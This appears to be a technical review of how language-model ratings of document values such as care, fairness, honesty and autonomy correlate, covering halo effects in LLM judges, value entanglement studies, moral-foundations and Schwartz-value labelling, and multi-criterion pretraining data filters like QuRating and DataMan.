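An ordinary accuracy check would not have identified the models with the strongest halo. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated about equally well with the human totals (0.50 and 0.51), but their residual halo was 0.49 and 0.15, respectively.

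It is unclear whether the models show more residual halo than people. Sunkavalli first compared them with trained raters of English essays, whose residual halo was between 0 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. The models showed somewhat more than the pooled human figure, but they had marked different essays on a different rubric. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters. The models' median was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli therefore found no credible evidence that the models show more halo than trained raters, but ran this check after seeing the earlier result and considers the question unresolved.

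The human raters' figures rose from at most 0.26 in the first analysis to at least 0.36 in the second, although their scores were the same. A likely reason is that the statistical model estimates an essay's quality from all of its raters together. When only two people are in the analysis, any impression they share becomes part of the estimated quality and does not appear in the residuals. When 11 language models are added, the estimate mostly reflects the models' scores, and whatever the two people see differently from the models counts as their halo. The comparison therefore probably makes the language models look better than they should relative to the human raters.

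This also limits what the figure of 0.264 can show about document value scores. If all 12 models gave higher scores for the same fluent phrasing, the effect would raise the essay's estimated quality and wouldn't appear in any model's residuals. The method detects only impressions peculiar to one rater, but a developer who relies on a single model needs to worry about shared ones too.

Sunkavalli also tested a remedy, scoring each competency in a separate call without the model's other scores in context. Six of the cheaper models rescored 125 essays this way. Residual halo fell for five of the six, and the median across all six fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This was an exploratory test on a small sample, but the effect is large and the remedy is simple.

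Scoring each criterion in a separate call costs more, though not in proportion to the number of criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch compared separate calls with scoring the whole rubric at once, using three current low-cost models on nine sets of texts with human labels. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for two of the models and 1.2 times as much for the third. The choice made little difference to how the models' accuracy compared with that of cheaper classifiers. It could still matter for a value rubric, because two methods can be equally accurate on average while one confuses the dimensions more.

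### Five criteria on a chatbot benchmark

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found much higher correlations than Sunkavalli did. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. A language model acts as judge and compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. They asked four judges for verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall verdict, all in one response. They told the judges not to mix the criteria, but the rank correlations, averaged over the four judges, were still above 0.93 for most pairs.

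The correlations could be calculated across single judgments, each about one answer to one question, or across the average scores of the chatbots under test. It is unclear from the description of the correlation matrix which was used, and the difference matters because averaging can greatly inflate correlations.

Suppose 10% of the variance in each criterion's scores comes from differences in general ability between chatbots, which all the criteria share. The other 90% varies from question to question and is unrelated between criteria. Single judgments on two criteria then correlate at only 0.10. Averaging each chatbot's scores over 500 questions divides the 90% by 500, leaving 0.18% of the original variance, so the averages correlate at 10/10.18, or 0.98.

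The dozen or so chatbots very likely differed widely in general ability, since they ranged from a 2022 model with 125 million parameters to versions of GPT-4. Any sensible judge would find the tiny model worse on nearly everything.

The overall verdicts also suggest that the criterion scores were less alike in single judgments. Feuer and colleagues used regression to test how well the five criterion scores predicted the overall verdict on the same answer. The scores left 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. If an overall impression had determined all five scores, they should have predicted the verdict well.

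A judge that followed its instructions would produce unexplained variance, because the instructions told it to decide how much each criterion mattered for the question at hand, while the regression used one set of weights for all questions. The researchers instead interpret the unexplained variance as judges departing from their own rubric, and a follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), treats it as a bias to be controlled. Technical failures may also have contributed. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the researchers could not extract about 13% of the scores in one set of runs and 17% in another, and recorded them as "no preference" by default.

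GPT-3.5-Turbo gave no usable safety verdict in 33% of cases, often because it answered "N/A". Many questions in the benchmark presumably raise no safety issue, so "N/A" may be the right answer. Recording "N/A" as a tie mixes comparisons where safety is irrelevant with those where both answers are equally safe. The same problem arises when a document is scored on a value that doesn't apply to it, such as a cake recipe scored for fairness.

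Some of the correlation may also come from the rubric, which described short answers as typically scoring higher on both correctness and conciseness. If a judge followed these hints, length alone would make the two scores correlate.

Feuer and colleagues also ran an ablation in which the judges scored correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The absolute scores changed greatly, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed largely the same. They conclude that scoring everything together did not cause the problems they found. However, the ranking could stay stable even if the criteria became much less correlated across single answers, for the same reason that averages correlate so strongly. The ablation therefore doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's result that separate calls reduce halo.

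The benchmark normally converts verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into one number per player. After the conversion, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the ranking, though they had explained so little of the variance in single verdicts. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides disagreement by forcing the chatbots into a consistent order. This seems right, but the 99.8% figure is less impressive than it looks. If the regression had one row per chatbot, it fitted five criteria to about a dozen chatbots that differ mostly in general ability, so a close fit was to be expected.

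Correlations between document value scores matter most across single documents, because developers keep or reject documents one at a time. A researcher who first averaged the scores for each website would probably find that care, fairness, honesty and autonomy looked nearly identical, mainly because some websites are better than others overall.

### When one kind of good affects another

A model might also confuse the values themselves, which would distort its scores even when it scores one quality at a time. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested for this with texts in which two qualities were unrelated by design.

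The researchers began with 17 sentences describing actions that ranged from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling counterfeit cancer drugs. They wrote each sentence in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, for 68 in total. One group of people rated how moral the action was and a different group rated the grammar, with an average of 41 raters per sentence. The two sets of human ratings correlated at only 0.05, so people judged morality almost independently of grammar.

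Several openly available models had trouble rating grammar separately from morality. The two ratings correlated at 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B, which is about ten times the size of the 7B model. Qwen2.5 7B gave the grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" an average grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, while a sentence about using retirement savings for clean water projects received 9.29.

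Morality distorted the grammar ratings, but grammar barely affected the morality ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's morality ratings correlated at 0.97 with human morality ratings and only 0.06 with human grammar ratings. Its grammar ratings correlated at 0.72 with human grammar ratings, but also at 0.45 with human morality ratings. The correlation between the model's two scores can't show which one distorted the other. Cho and colleagues could tell because they had human ratings of both the morality and the grammar of each sentence.

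Morality and grammar ratings may correlate because immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences are both rare in training text, and the model gives lower ratings to anything unusual. The researchers checked this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. When they used sentences with similar perplexity at every level of grammar, the correlation in Qwen2.5 7B was still 0.40. In another test, they suppressed the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to morality, and its grammar ratings moved closer to human ratings.

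The closed commercial models that Cho and colleagues tested showed no significant confusion of morality and grammar, but the test used 68 sentences built from only 17 actions and could have missed a weak effect. Two of the smaller closed models did mix morality with economic value. For that test, the researchers added an object of known price to the background of each sentence, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Ratings of economic value correlated with morality at 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, although the prices were unrelated to the deeds. This part of the study had no human comparison, and because the prompt asked for the economic value of the sentence, a person might also have thought that a donated kidney was worth more than a cheap watch.

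The models confused grammar with morality even though they rated the two in separate tasks. Separate calls prevent a model from adjusting one score to match another, but they don't help if the model already treats good conduct as part of good grammar.

Bad grammar barely affected the morality ratings, which is weak evidence against the worry that a general factor in document value scores only reflects good prose. But the sentences were short, the deeds were extreme, and spelling and grammar are only part of what makes a web page seem well written. The study also compared morality with other kinds of good, and didn't test whether one moral value, such as care, affects ratings of another, such as honesty. Two moral values are closer in meaning than morality and grammar, so confusion between them seems at least as likely.

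### Crowd raters and experts

If halo comes from rating carelessly or without training, experts should separate the dimensions better than members of the public. The corpus that Ng and colleagues built seems to support this. It contains 5,285 arguments from debate forums, question-and-answer sites and restaurant reviews. Raters scored them from 1 to 5 on overall quality and on three dimensions: cogency (the argument's logic), effectiveness (how well it persuades) and reasonableness (how much it helps settle the issue).

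The experts were linguists who had trained on the guidelines and discussed practice cases together. The crowd raters received written instructions with guiding questions but did not join those discussions. For the debate posts, the crowd's average scores on different dimensions had correlations between 0.83 and 0.96. The experts' scores correlated less strongly across dimensions, and Ng and colleagues conclude that experts put more effort into telling the dimensions apart.

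They may be right, but the two groups also differed in size. Each crowd score averages ten people's ratings, while each expert score comes from one to three. Random error lowers correlations, and averaging more ratings reduces that error. Suppose cogency and effectiveness were the same thing, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.3, roughly the level of agreement among experts in the pilot studies. Scores on the two dimensions would then correlate at 0.81 when averaged over ten raters, 0.56 over three and 0.30 with a single rater, even if the crowd and the experts were equally discerning. This assumes that a rater's errors on different dimensions are independent; halo would raise all three figures.

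A fairer method would be to repeatedly draw three crowd raters at random for each argument and compare their averages with those of three experts. The experts' overall scores correlated considerably more with each dimension than the dimensions did with one another, as one would expect if the experts were combining separate judgments. This sign of discernment doesn't depend on comparing groups of different sizes.

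The same caution applies to language models. A developer who averages ten runs of a model will see higher correlations between values than one who uses a single run, but the increase is not evidence for or against halo.

### A test that separates the causes

A good test starts with texts whose values vary independently, as morality and grammar did in Cho and colleagues' sentences. A researcher could take 20 situations, such as a family discussing care for an elderly parent, and write 16 versions of each, one for every combination of high and low care, fairness, honesty and autonomy. Writing each version once in polished and once in clumsy prose would produce 640 texts. Because every combination occurs equally often, the four values don't correlate, and any correlation in the scores must come from the rater or from a failure to write the texts as planned.

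Honesty and autonomy are the hardest pair to separate because tricking readers violates both. The low-autonomy versions should rely on pressure or ignoring people's wishes and contain no false statements. A separate group of people should rate the texts for each value to check that the writers separated the values.

The researcher next has language models score the texts in three ways, each of which removes one possible cause of correlation:

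| Who scores the four values | What can still make the scores correlate |
|---|---|
| One model, in a single call | Adjusting one score to match another, the model's own confusions, confusions that models share |
| One model, in four separate calls | The model's own confusions, confusions that models share |
| A different model for each value | Confusions that models share |

Suppose the average correlation were 0.45 with a single call, 0.25 with separate calls and 0.10 with different models. The researcher would conclude that scoring all the values together was the largest problem and that separate calls were worth their cost. If the figures were instead 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40, neither separate calls nor different models would help much, and the rubric's definitions would need work. Different models may have different amounts of random error, so the researcher should correct for unreliability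 before comparing the three figures.

The last arrangement is weaker than it looks, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models with Jev, a commercial classifier that chooses between fixed answers without writing any text. For the 84 wrong answers on graded scales in which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, against about 50% if their errors had been independent. Human raters had disagreed about most of these texts, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. Even so, a high correlation between scores from different models may only reflect shared errors, though a low one is good evidence that the dimensions are separate.

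With the written texts, a researcher can also calculate how much each score rises when a text changes from low to high on one value and everything else stays the same, which is more informative than a correlation. For example, making a text kinder might add 0.8 points to its honesty score, while making it more honest might add nothing to its care score. A developer could then tell the model, with examples, not to raise the honesty score for warmth. The same calculation for polished and clumsy prose would show how much style affects each score.

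Texts written for a test are more consistent than web pages, which may be kind in one paragraph and manipulative in the next. A rater may rely more on its overall impression when the evidence is mixed, so it is worth having people score a few hundred ordinary documents as well, with a separate group for each value, and then having the model score the same documents. The mix of documents affects both sets of scores equally, so if honesty and care correlate at 0.3 in the human scores and 0.7 in the model's, after correction for random error, the extra 0.4 comes from the model.

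## Evidence from ratings of moral content in text

Nobody seems to have published a factor analysis of value scores across a web or pretraining corpus. The closest evidence comes from studies where people or language models labelled tweets, news stories, arguments and model outputs for moral content. These studies mostly use lists of values from psychology, which only partly match care, fairness, honesty and respect for autonomy, and which cover honesty least well.

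### Moral foundations in posts and news

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, traces moral judgments to five kinds of intuition: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) pools three large collections of texts labelled for these foundations and calculates how strongly the labels correlate. The collections are the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, with about 35,000 tweets on subjects such as Black Lives Matter and the 2016 US presidential election; a similar corpus of about 18,000 Reddit comments; and 34,000 excerpts from the news articles used to build the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of morally charged words. Trained students labelled the tweets and comments, and crowd workers labelled the news.

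Each label is a yes or a no, so the correlations are phi coefficients, the ordinary correlation between two columns of 1s and 0s. All ten were positive and small:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.21 | | | |
| Loyalty | 0.17 | 0.19 | | |
| Authority | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 | |
| Sanctity | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The first eigenvalue computed from these ten numbers is 1.73 and the others are all below 1, so Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would both keep one factor. But the first component accounts for only 35% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 4.4 out of a possible 5. The foundations share a weak common factor and otherwise vary almost independently. Averaging the five labels would lose about two thirds of the variation between texts.

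The theory also puts the care and fairness foundations in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. Pairs from the same group correlate at 0.21 on average and pairs from different groups at 0.16, so the grouping barely shows in these texts.

Yes-or-no labels make the relations between foundations look weaker than they are. Suppose two foundations each appear in 20% of texts and have a phi of 0.20. A text that contains the first then has a 36% chance of containing the second, compared with 16% for a text that lacks the first. If the labels came from splitting normally distributed scores at a threshold, those scores would correlate at about 0.36. Even if all five foundations correlated that strongly, the participation ratio would be 3.3.

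Halo effects and document mix can't explain the low correlations between the foundations, because both would raise them. Random disagreement between annotators lowers the correlations, so the true values are probably somewhat higher.

The labels, unlike document value scores, record whether a text involves a moral foundation, not whether the text upholds it. A tweet telling parents to teach their children to obey the law gets the authority label, and so would a tweet urging people to ignore the police.

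### Joint and separate labelling

Chen and colleagues also tested language models as labellers, and their results complicate the advice to score every value in a separate call. On the Reddit comments, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels better when one prompt asked about all five foundations than when each foundation had its own prompt. To find out why, the researchers used separate prompts again but told the model which of the other four foundations the joint prompt had found in the text. This evidently helped, raising the F1 score from 0.17 to 0.47 for authority and from 0.35 to 0.58 for care.

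A model that uses one label as a clue to another may also exaggerate the correlation between them. Separate calls are therefore safer for counting dimensions, although a joint call might select better documents.

Chen and colleagues also tested liberty, a later addition to the theory and the foundation closest to respect for autonomy. One test used short stories that psychologists had written to illustrate a single foundation each. GPT-4o-mini made one mistake in identifying the stories about liberty, for an F1 score of 0.97. So a model can recognise a value like autonomy when nothing else in the text competes with it, which is rarely the case in web documents.

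### Questionnaires and documents

Psychologists have long disagreed about how many factors the Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures. Moral foundations theory predicts five, but critics have found that five factors often fit people's answers poorly. Some critics prefer two broad factors that match the two groups above. The theory's proponents later split fairness into equality and proportionality.

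Some of the trouble may come from the questions. When Chen and colleagues had a language model judge which foundations each question involves, it linked 4 of the 30 to two foundations. One of these says that governments should make laws that treat everyone fairly. It counts only towards the fairness score, but the model also linked it to authority. If people who value authority agree with it more strongly for that reason, their fairness scores rise. A question in a rubric for rating documents could have the same fault.

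Language models can fill in the questionnaire themselves. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares average answers across models and finds the strongest correlations among loyalty, authority and sanctity, as the theory predicts. Care correlated strongly with authority and sanctity but not with fairness. The paper attributes this to developers training all their models to avoid toxic output, whatever other values the models express.

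Any of these correlations may differ from those across documents. Questionnaire answers show which concerns tend to go together in the same person or model, while document labels show which concerns tend to come up in the same text, and that depends heavily on the topic.

Suppose half the users of a forum write about morality in 60% of their posts and the other half in 10%. Each moral post is equally likely to be about care or authority, and never about both. The users who write most about care also write most about authority, so the two correlate almost perfectly across users. A developer who selects documents needs the correlation across posts, which is −0.21 because no post is about both.

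### Certainty, importance and moral conviction in tweets

*From Traces to Measures*, by Simons, Wong and colleagues (2024), is the study closest in method to a factor analysis of document value scores. It was designed to measure three properties of the opinions in tweets: how certain the author is, how much the issue matters to the author, and how far the opinion rests on moral belief. The study adapted 19 statements from psychological questionnaires, such as "This issue is important to the author personally". GPT-3.5 Instruct, an old model by current standards, rated 4,063 tweets against each statement on a five-point agreement scale. Each rating used a separate prompt, and the 77,197 prompts cost about $15 in total.

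The researchers ran an exploratory factor analysis with polychoric correlations on a third of the tweets (1,354). Parallel analysis suggested five factors instead of the expected three. One was recognisably certainty, another was moral conviction, and importance was split across two more. The fifth had no clear meaning.

Importance split mostly because of how the statements were worded. Two of the statements were negative, such as "The author does not care personally about this issue", and they formed a separate factor with one positive statement. People's answers to questionnaires often show the same pattern. A rubric that mixed "the text is honest" with "the text misleads the reader" could produce two honesty factors that reflect only the phrasing.

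Several statements also loaded on the wrong factor. Three of the seven certainty statements loaded mainly on moral conviction, at 0.72, 0.76 and 0.82. Two of these were about whether the author thinks their attitude is "correct" or "the right way to think and feel", so the model may have taken certainty about being right for a moral stance. One moral statement, about "fundamental right and wrong", loaded on the meaningless fifth factor. (The paper's text and its table of loadings disagree about which certainty statements the researchers kept. The table is more plausible, because the text keeps the statement with the loading of 0.82.)

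After the researchers dropped the worst statements, each scale was reasonably consistent, with an alpha between 0.82 and 0.87. But the three scales correlated with each other at more than 0.62, so an average of all three would keep at least about 75% of their variance. The model's ratings distinguished certainty, importance and moral conviction to some extent, but a single score for strength of opinion would have lost fairly little.

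Separate prompts reduce the halo effect but don't rule it out. The mix of documents probably contributes too, since some of the tweets took no position on the issue and would presumably have scored low on all three scales.

A comparison with human labels gave a reason to doubt the scales themselves. People had classified each tweet as for, against or neutral towards an issue. Strong opinions should be more common in tweets on either side than in neutral ones, but only supportive tweets scored higher than neutral ones, and opposing tweets scored slightly lower. Simons and colleagues suggest that the statements might have measured something like strength of positive evaluation. A document rater with the same fault would give an honest, caring text a lower score for criticising something.

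### One dimension in GPT-4's picture of the world

In *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality*, Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson (2024) studied a model's ratings for countries rather than documents. They asked the October 2023 version of GPT-4 to estimate how justifiable the average person in each of 63 countries considers 18 kinds of behaviour, from divorce to accepting a bribe. They then compared its estimates with independent averages from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

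The survey averages needed two components, which together explained 78% of the variance, while GPT-4's estimates needed only one, which also explained 78%. In the surveys, sexual and personal matters such as abortion, homosexuality and casual sex loaded on one component, and violence and dishonesty, such as theft and tax fraud, loaded on the other. The correlation between a country's tolerance of the personal matters and its tolerance of violence and dishonesty was near zero in the surveys (0.14) but strongly negative in GPT-4's estimates (−0.86).

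GPT-4 seems to have based its estimates for each country on how liberal or conservative it judged the country to be. Its ratings of how liberal each country was correlated at 0.93 with its estimates for personal matters and at −0.85 with its estimates for violence and dishonesty. This worked well for personal matters, where its country averages correlated at 0.85 with the surveys, but poorly for violence and dishonesty, where the correlation was 0.23. Armenia and the Philippines differed more in their tolerance of violence and dishonesty than any other two countries surveyed, yet GPT-4 gave them nearly the same estimate.

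The result looks like a halo effect based on an overall impression of the country instead of the document. The mix of countries can't explain it, because the surveys covered the same countries. As with the grammar ratings that Cho and colleagues collected, comparison with the human data shows that the model added a correlation of its own.

We might expect less of this in document ratings, because a rater can read the document, whereas GPT-4 had to estimate opinions from memory and may have relied on a stereotype where it knew little. Newer models may also know more about the countries. The risk is probably greatest for documents that contain little about a value, because the rater then has to guess.

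The study also shows that, even when there is one general factor, an average preserves it only if the dimensions load on it in the same direction. GPT-4's two sets of estimates are strongly negatively correlated, so after standardising, their average would keep only 7% of the variance, while their difference would keep the other 93%.

### Schwartz's circle

In the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, some values oppose each other by nature. His original version has ten basic values in a circle, which Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, sort into four groups:

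| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement |

Schwartz arranged ten values in a circle, where neighbouring values express compatible motives and opposite values compete. He based them on a questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers answered in 20 countries, and a later version divides the circle into 19 values. Benevolence is concern for people close to oneself, and universalism is concern for all people and for nature. Self-direction, which means independent thought and action, is the closest of the ten to autonomy.

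Multidimensional scaling can recover the circle of values from people's answers. The method places the values on a flat map so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) reports that the map is roughly circular for human data, and applies the same method to the answers of language models.

Suppose the ten values are evenly spaced around a circle and the correlation between any two is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbouring values then correlate at 0.81 and opposite values at −1. There are exactly two components, each with half the variance. An average of the ten standardised scores is useless in this case because it is the same for everyone: each high score is offset by an equally low score on the opposite value. Real answers are less regular, partly because some people rate nearly everything as important.

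Opposed values can be positively correlated in texts. In 5,270 short arguments labelled by crowd workers, Chen and colleagues found the highest correlation, 0.32, between the neighbouring values hedonism and stimulation. The second highest, 0.21, was between two opposed values, security and self-direction. Self-direction and conformity, also opposed, correlated at 0.16. The paper lists only the ten strongest of the 45 pairs, so it doesn't show whether any others were negatively correlated.

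The likely reason is that people argue about conflicts between values. An argument for compulsory cycle helmets might mention both safety and the freedom to choose. It would then count as showing both values, whereas a signed scale would give it a positive score for security and a negative one for self-direction. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier project that labelled whether a Reddit post mentions a value and whether it supports or opposes that value. The project found strong opposition to conformity in forums for vegans and for people who want to abolish the monarchy. Labels for presence alone would have made these forums seem to strongly support conformity.

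### How people and models label Schwartz's values

Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 people rate 5,211 posts from real users' X feeds on the 19 refined values. Agreement between raters was low. For example, everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Ratings from an off-the-shelf GPT model matched people's ratings even less closely than people's ratings matched each other. The researchers think much of the disagreement reflects real differences in how people read posts. When they adapted a model to individual raters, its predictions matched a person's ratings better than other people's ratings did.

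If they are right, the number of dimensions may depend on whose ratings are used, and averaging over raters would hide that. One reader might see humility and concern for others as the same thing in a text, and another might distinguish them.

The raters' procedure would also affect a factor analysis. To save time, they first marked which broad groups of values were present, then looked for narrower values only within those groups. Suppose raters mark a group as present in 30% of posts, and then mark each of two values inside it half the time, independently. The procedure alone would make the two values correlate at 0.41 across all posts. A developer who saves money by asking a model about detailed values only when it answers yes to a general question would create the same false factor.

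A July 2026 study by Chetvergov and colleagues shows which of Schwartz's values models mistake for one another. They gave 21 model runs 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and asked for the value each text expressed most clearly, plus two alternatives. One run produced too many unusable answers, so the error analysis covers the other 20, which picked the expected value 68% of the time and included it among their three choices 89% of the time.

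About 51% of the errors were to a neighbouring value on the circle. The researchers estimated that 24% would be expected by chance, given how often each model used each label. The models therefore usually found the right region of the circle. However, many of the confusions went mainly one way:

| Value the text expressed | Value the model chose | Share of texts | Share for the reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
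| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The first of these errors matters most for a rubric that scores both care and fairness. Chetvergov and colleagues warn that it can turn a demand for equal access into a story about charitable care. A document rater that made the same error would give a text about equal rights a high score for care, regardless of its fairness score. The error rate varied greatly between models, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B made this error on 80% of the universalism texts.

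Some of the confusion may come from the labels. The prompt gave the models only the names of the values, and "universalism" is a less familiar word than "benevolence". Human annotators also found the choice hard. Even with definitions and examples, two people picked the same value for only 62% of the texts. But the main confusions remained when the researchers kept only the 611 texts on which both people agreed with the reference label.

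The study can't show how many factors there are. Each text gets one main value, which rules out the other nine, so the labels must correlate negatively. If a rater used all ten equally often, every pair would correlate at −0.11 regardless of the texts. The researchers also chose equal numbers of texts for each value, and only texts on which two labelling models agreed, so the sample provides little evidence about how values combine in ordinary writing.

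### Five factors in the output of language models

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the factors underlying a list of values that they drew from text instead of a theory. They used one model to extract opinions from text written by language models and another to name the values behind those opinions. After removing near-duplicate values, they measured how strongly 693 "subjects" supported each remaining value. The subjects were 33 language models, each under 21 prompts that told it to favour particular values. A model scored the subjects' answers, and the researchers applied principal component analysis to the scores.

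| Factor | Some of its values, with loadings | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity 0.89, empathy 0.89, teamwork 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge 0.81, boldness 0.80, stability −0.70 | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | Realism 0.71, order 0.69, responsibility 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence 0.60, impact 0.53, achievement 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity 0.71, evidence-based 0.65, logic 0.62 | 0.72 |

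Equity and empathy, which are close to fairness and care, load almost equally on the first factor, and those loadings alone imply a correlation of about 0.79 between them. Objectivity and respect for evidence, the closest items here to honesty, belong to a separate factor. This is some reason to expect care and fairness scores to be harder to separate than care and honesty scores.

The evidence is weak, though, because the subjects were models under instruction. Prompting a model to care about others will probably raise its scores for both empathy and equity, so the choice of prompts partly determines which values go together, much as the choice of documents does in a corpus. The same model also scored all the values, so a halo effect could have strengthened the first factor. And the alphas are high partly because the researchers removed values that didn't load clearly.

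The five factors also fit new data poorly. When Ye and colleagues tested them on the half of the measurements they had held back, the factors scored 0.68 on the comparative fit index, where the usual standard is 0.95. Schwartz's four groups scored 0.56 and his ten values 0.23, which the researchers take as evidence for their own system. On RMSEA, a measure of misfit where lower is better, their system did slightly worse than both, at 0.12 compared with 0.10 and 0.11. The comparison also put Schwartz's systems at a disadvantage, because a program assigned the values to his categories by similarity of meaning.

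A weighted sum of the five factors predicted which of two models would score higher on a safety benchmark with 87% accuracy, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four groups, although the margins of error overlap. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality had positive weights, and risk-taking and self-competence had negative ones. An equally weighted average would count risk-taking in a model's favour as much as social responsibility, and so lose some of the scores' predictive value.

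## Evidence from ratings of pretraining documents on several qualities

The studies below rated the kind of documents that developers train language models on, often across hundreds of billions of tokens. In that respect they are closer to value scoring than any study of tweets or questionnaires. But they mostly rated quality, such as how educational or well written a document is, and few criteria resemble a value. The studies are therefore good evidence of how model-assigned scores relate across a large corpus and what happens when developers combine them, but weaker evidence of how care, fairness, honesty and respect for autonomy relate.

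### Four criteria judged in pairs

*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo judge texts on four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. The model compared two excerpts at a time and chose the one that, for example, had more educational value, rather than grading each one separately. In a small test with ten documents, its choices matched the researchers' own ranking better than its grades from 1 to 10 did.

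The researchers turned the choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that document B beats document A is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

where s_A and s_B are the two documents' ratings. Equal ratings give each document an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives an 88% chance of winning. GPT-3.5-turbo judged 250,000 pairs on each criterion. A smaller model then learned to predict the ratings and applied them to 260 billion tokens.

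Each criterion had its own prompt, because GPT-3.5-turbo did worse when one prompt covered all four. Judgments on different criteria mostly had correlations of 0.45 to 0.55, and the lowest was 0.29, between writing style and required expertise. If the other five correlations were all 0.5, the first component would account for 60% of the variance and the participation ratio would be 2.4.

The ratings themselves probably correlate more strongly than this, because choices between two documents weaken correlations in the same way as yes-or-no labels. If the ratings were normally distributed and every choice was clear-cut, a correlation of 0.5 between choices would correspond to 0.71 between ratings, and a correlation of 0.29 would correspond to 0.44. The first component would then account for 75% of the variance, and the participation ratio would be 1.7. The true figures probably lie between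 these and the uncorrected ones, because the researchers also recorded how confident the model was in each choice.

Wettig and colleagues next trained models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens selected by one criterion. They selected documents either by keeping only the highest-rated ones or by sampling, with better odds for higher-rated documents. The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks. A model trained on randomly chosen documents scored 44.9%.

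| Criterion | Highest-rated only | Weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8% | 46.2% |
| Required expertise | 43.9% | 46.0% |
| Writing style | 43.4% | 45.0% |

The criteria correlate positively, but they differ considerably in how well they work for selecting texts. Keeping only the texts that demand the most expertise was worse than choosing at random. The researchers also trained a model on documents drawn from the four lottery selections combined. It scored 45.7%, lower than the models for three of the four individual criteria. They suspect this was because a quarter of the texts came from the selection for writing style.

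Whether a high or a low score was better also depended on the test. Choosing documents that contained few facts, or that needed little expertise, improved results on all three tests of common sense. Any weights for combining these scores would therefore depend on which benchmarks the developer cared about.

Some texts scored high for educational value because they were about schools or universities, although they taught nothing. A rater could similarly confuse texts about honesty with honest texts. The researchers also rated web pages on which people describe themselves, and randomly sampled 10% of them. When the sampling favored pages rated high for required expertise, it kept 22% of the pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by people who called themselves "mommy". A developer who filters for quality before scoring values may therefore have already removed a lot of writing about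 looking after children.

### Fourteen criteria in one prompt

In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to help choose the criteria. They gave it documents that had been unusually easy or hard for another model to predict, and asked it why. After some revision they had 13 criteria, including coherence, creativity, professionalism and originality, plus an overall score. The criterion called accuracy covers grammar, spelling and clear references, not truth.

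GPT-4 scored about 357,000 documents from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria and then overall. (The paper also gives the number as 35,700, but its breakdown by source fits the larger figure.) Every pair of criteria correlated positively, and most correlations were below 0.8. The exceptions involved consistency of style and standard structure. The overall score correlated highly with each of the others, as expected, since GPT-4 gave it straight after them. All 14 scores came from a single prompt, so a halo effect could have raised the correlations.

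The criterion closest to a value is sensitivity, which measures whether a text handles sensitive topics appropriately and avoids inappropriate content. Its results illustrate the problem with scales that don't distinguish "absent" from "respected". Peng and colleagues print scores for ten sample texts, all of which received 5 for sensitivity. One was a string of random letters and digits that scored 1 on everything else. Another was a collection of spam messages about prizes the reader had supposedly won. The spam got a poor overall score of 2, but the rubric had no criterion for honesty.

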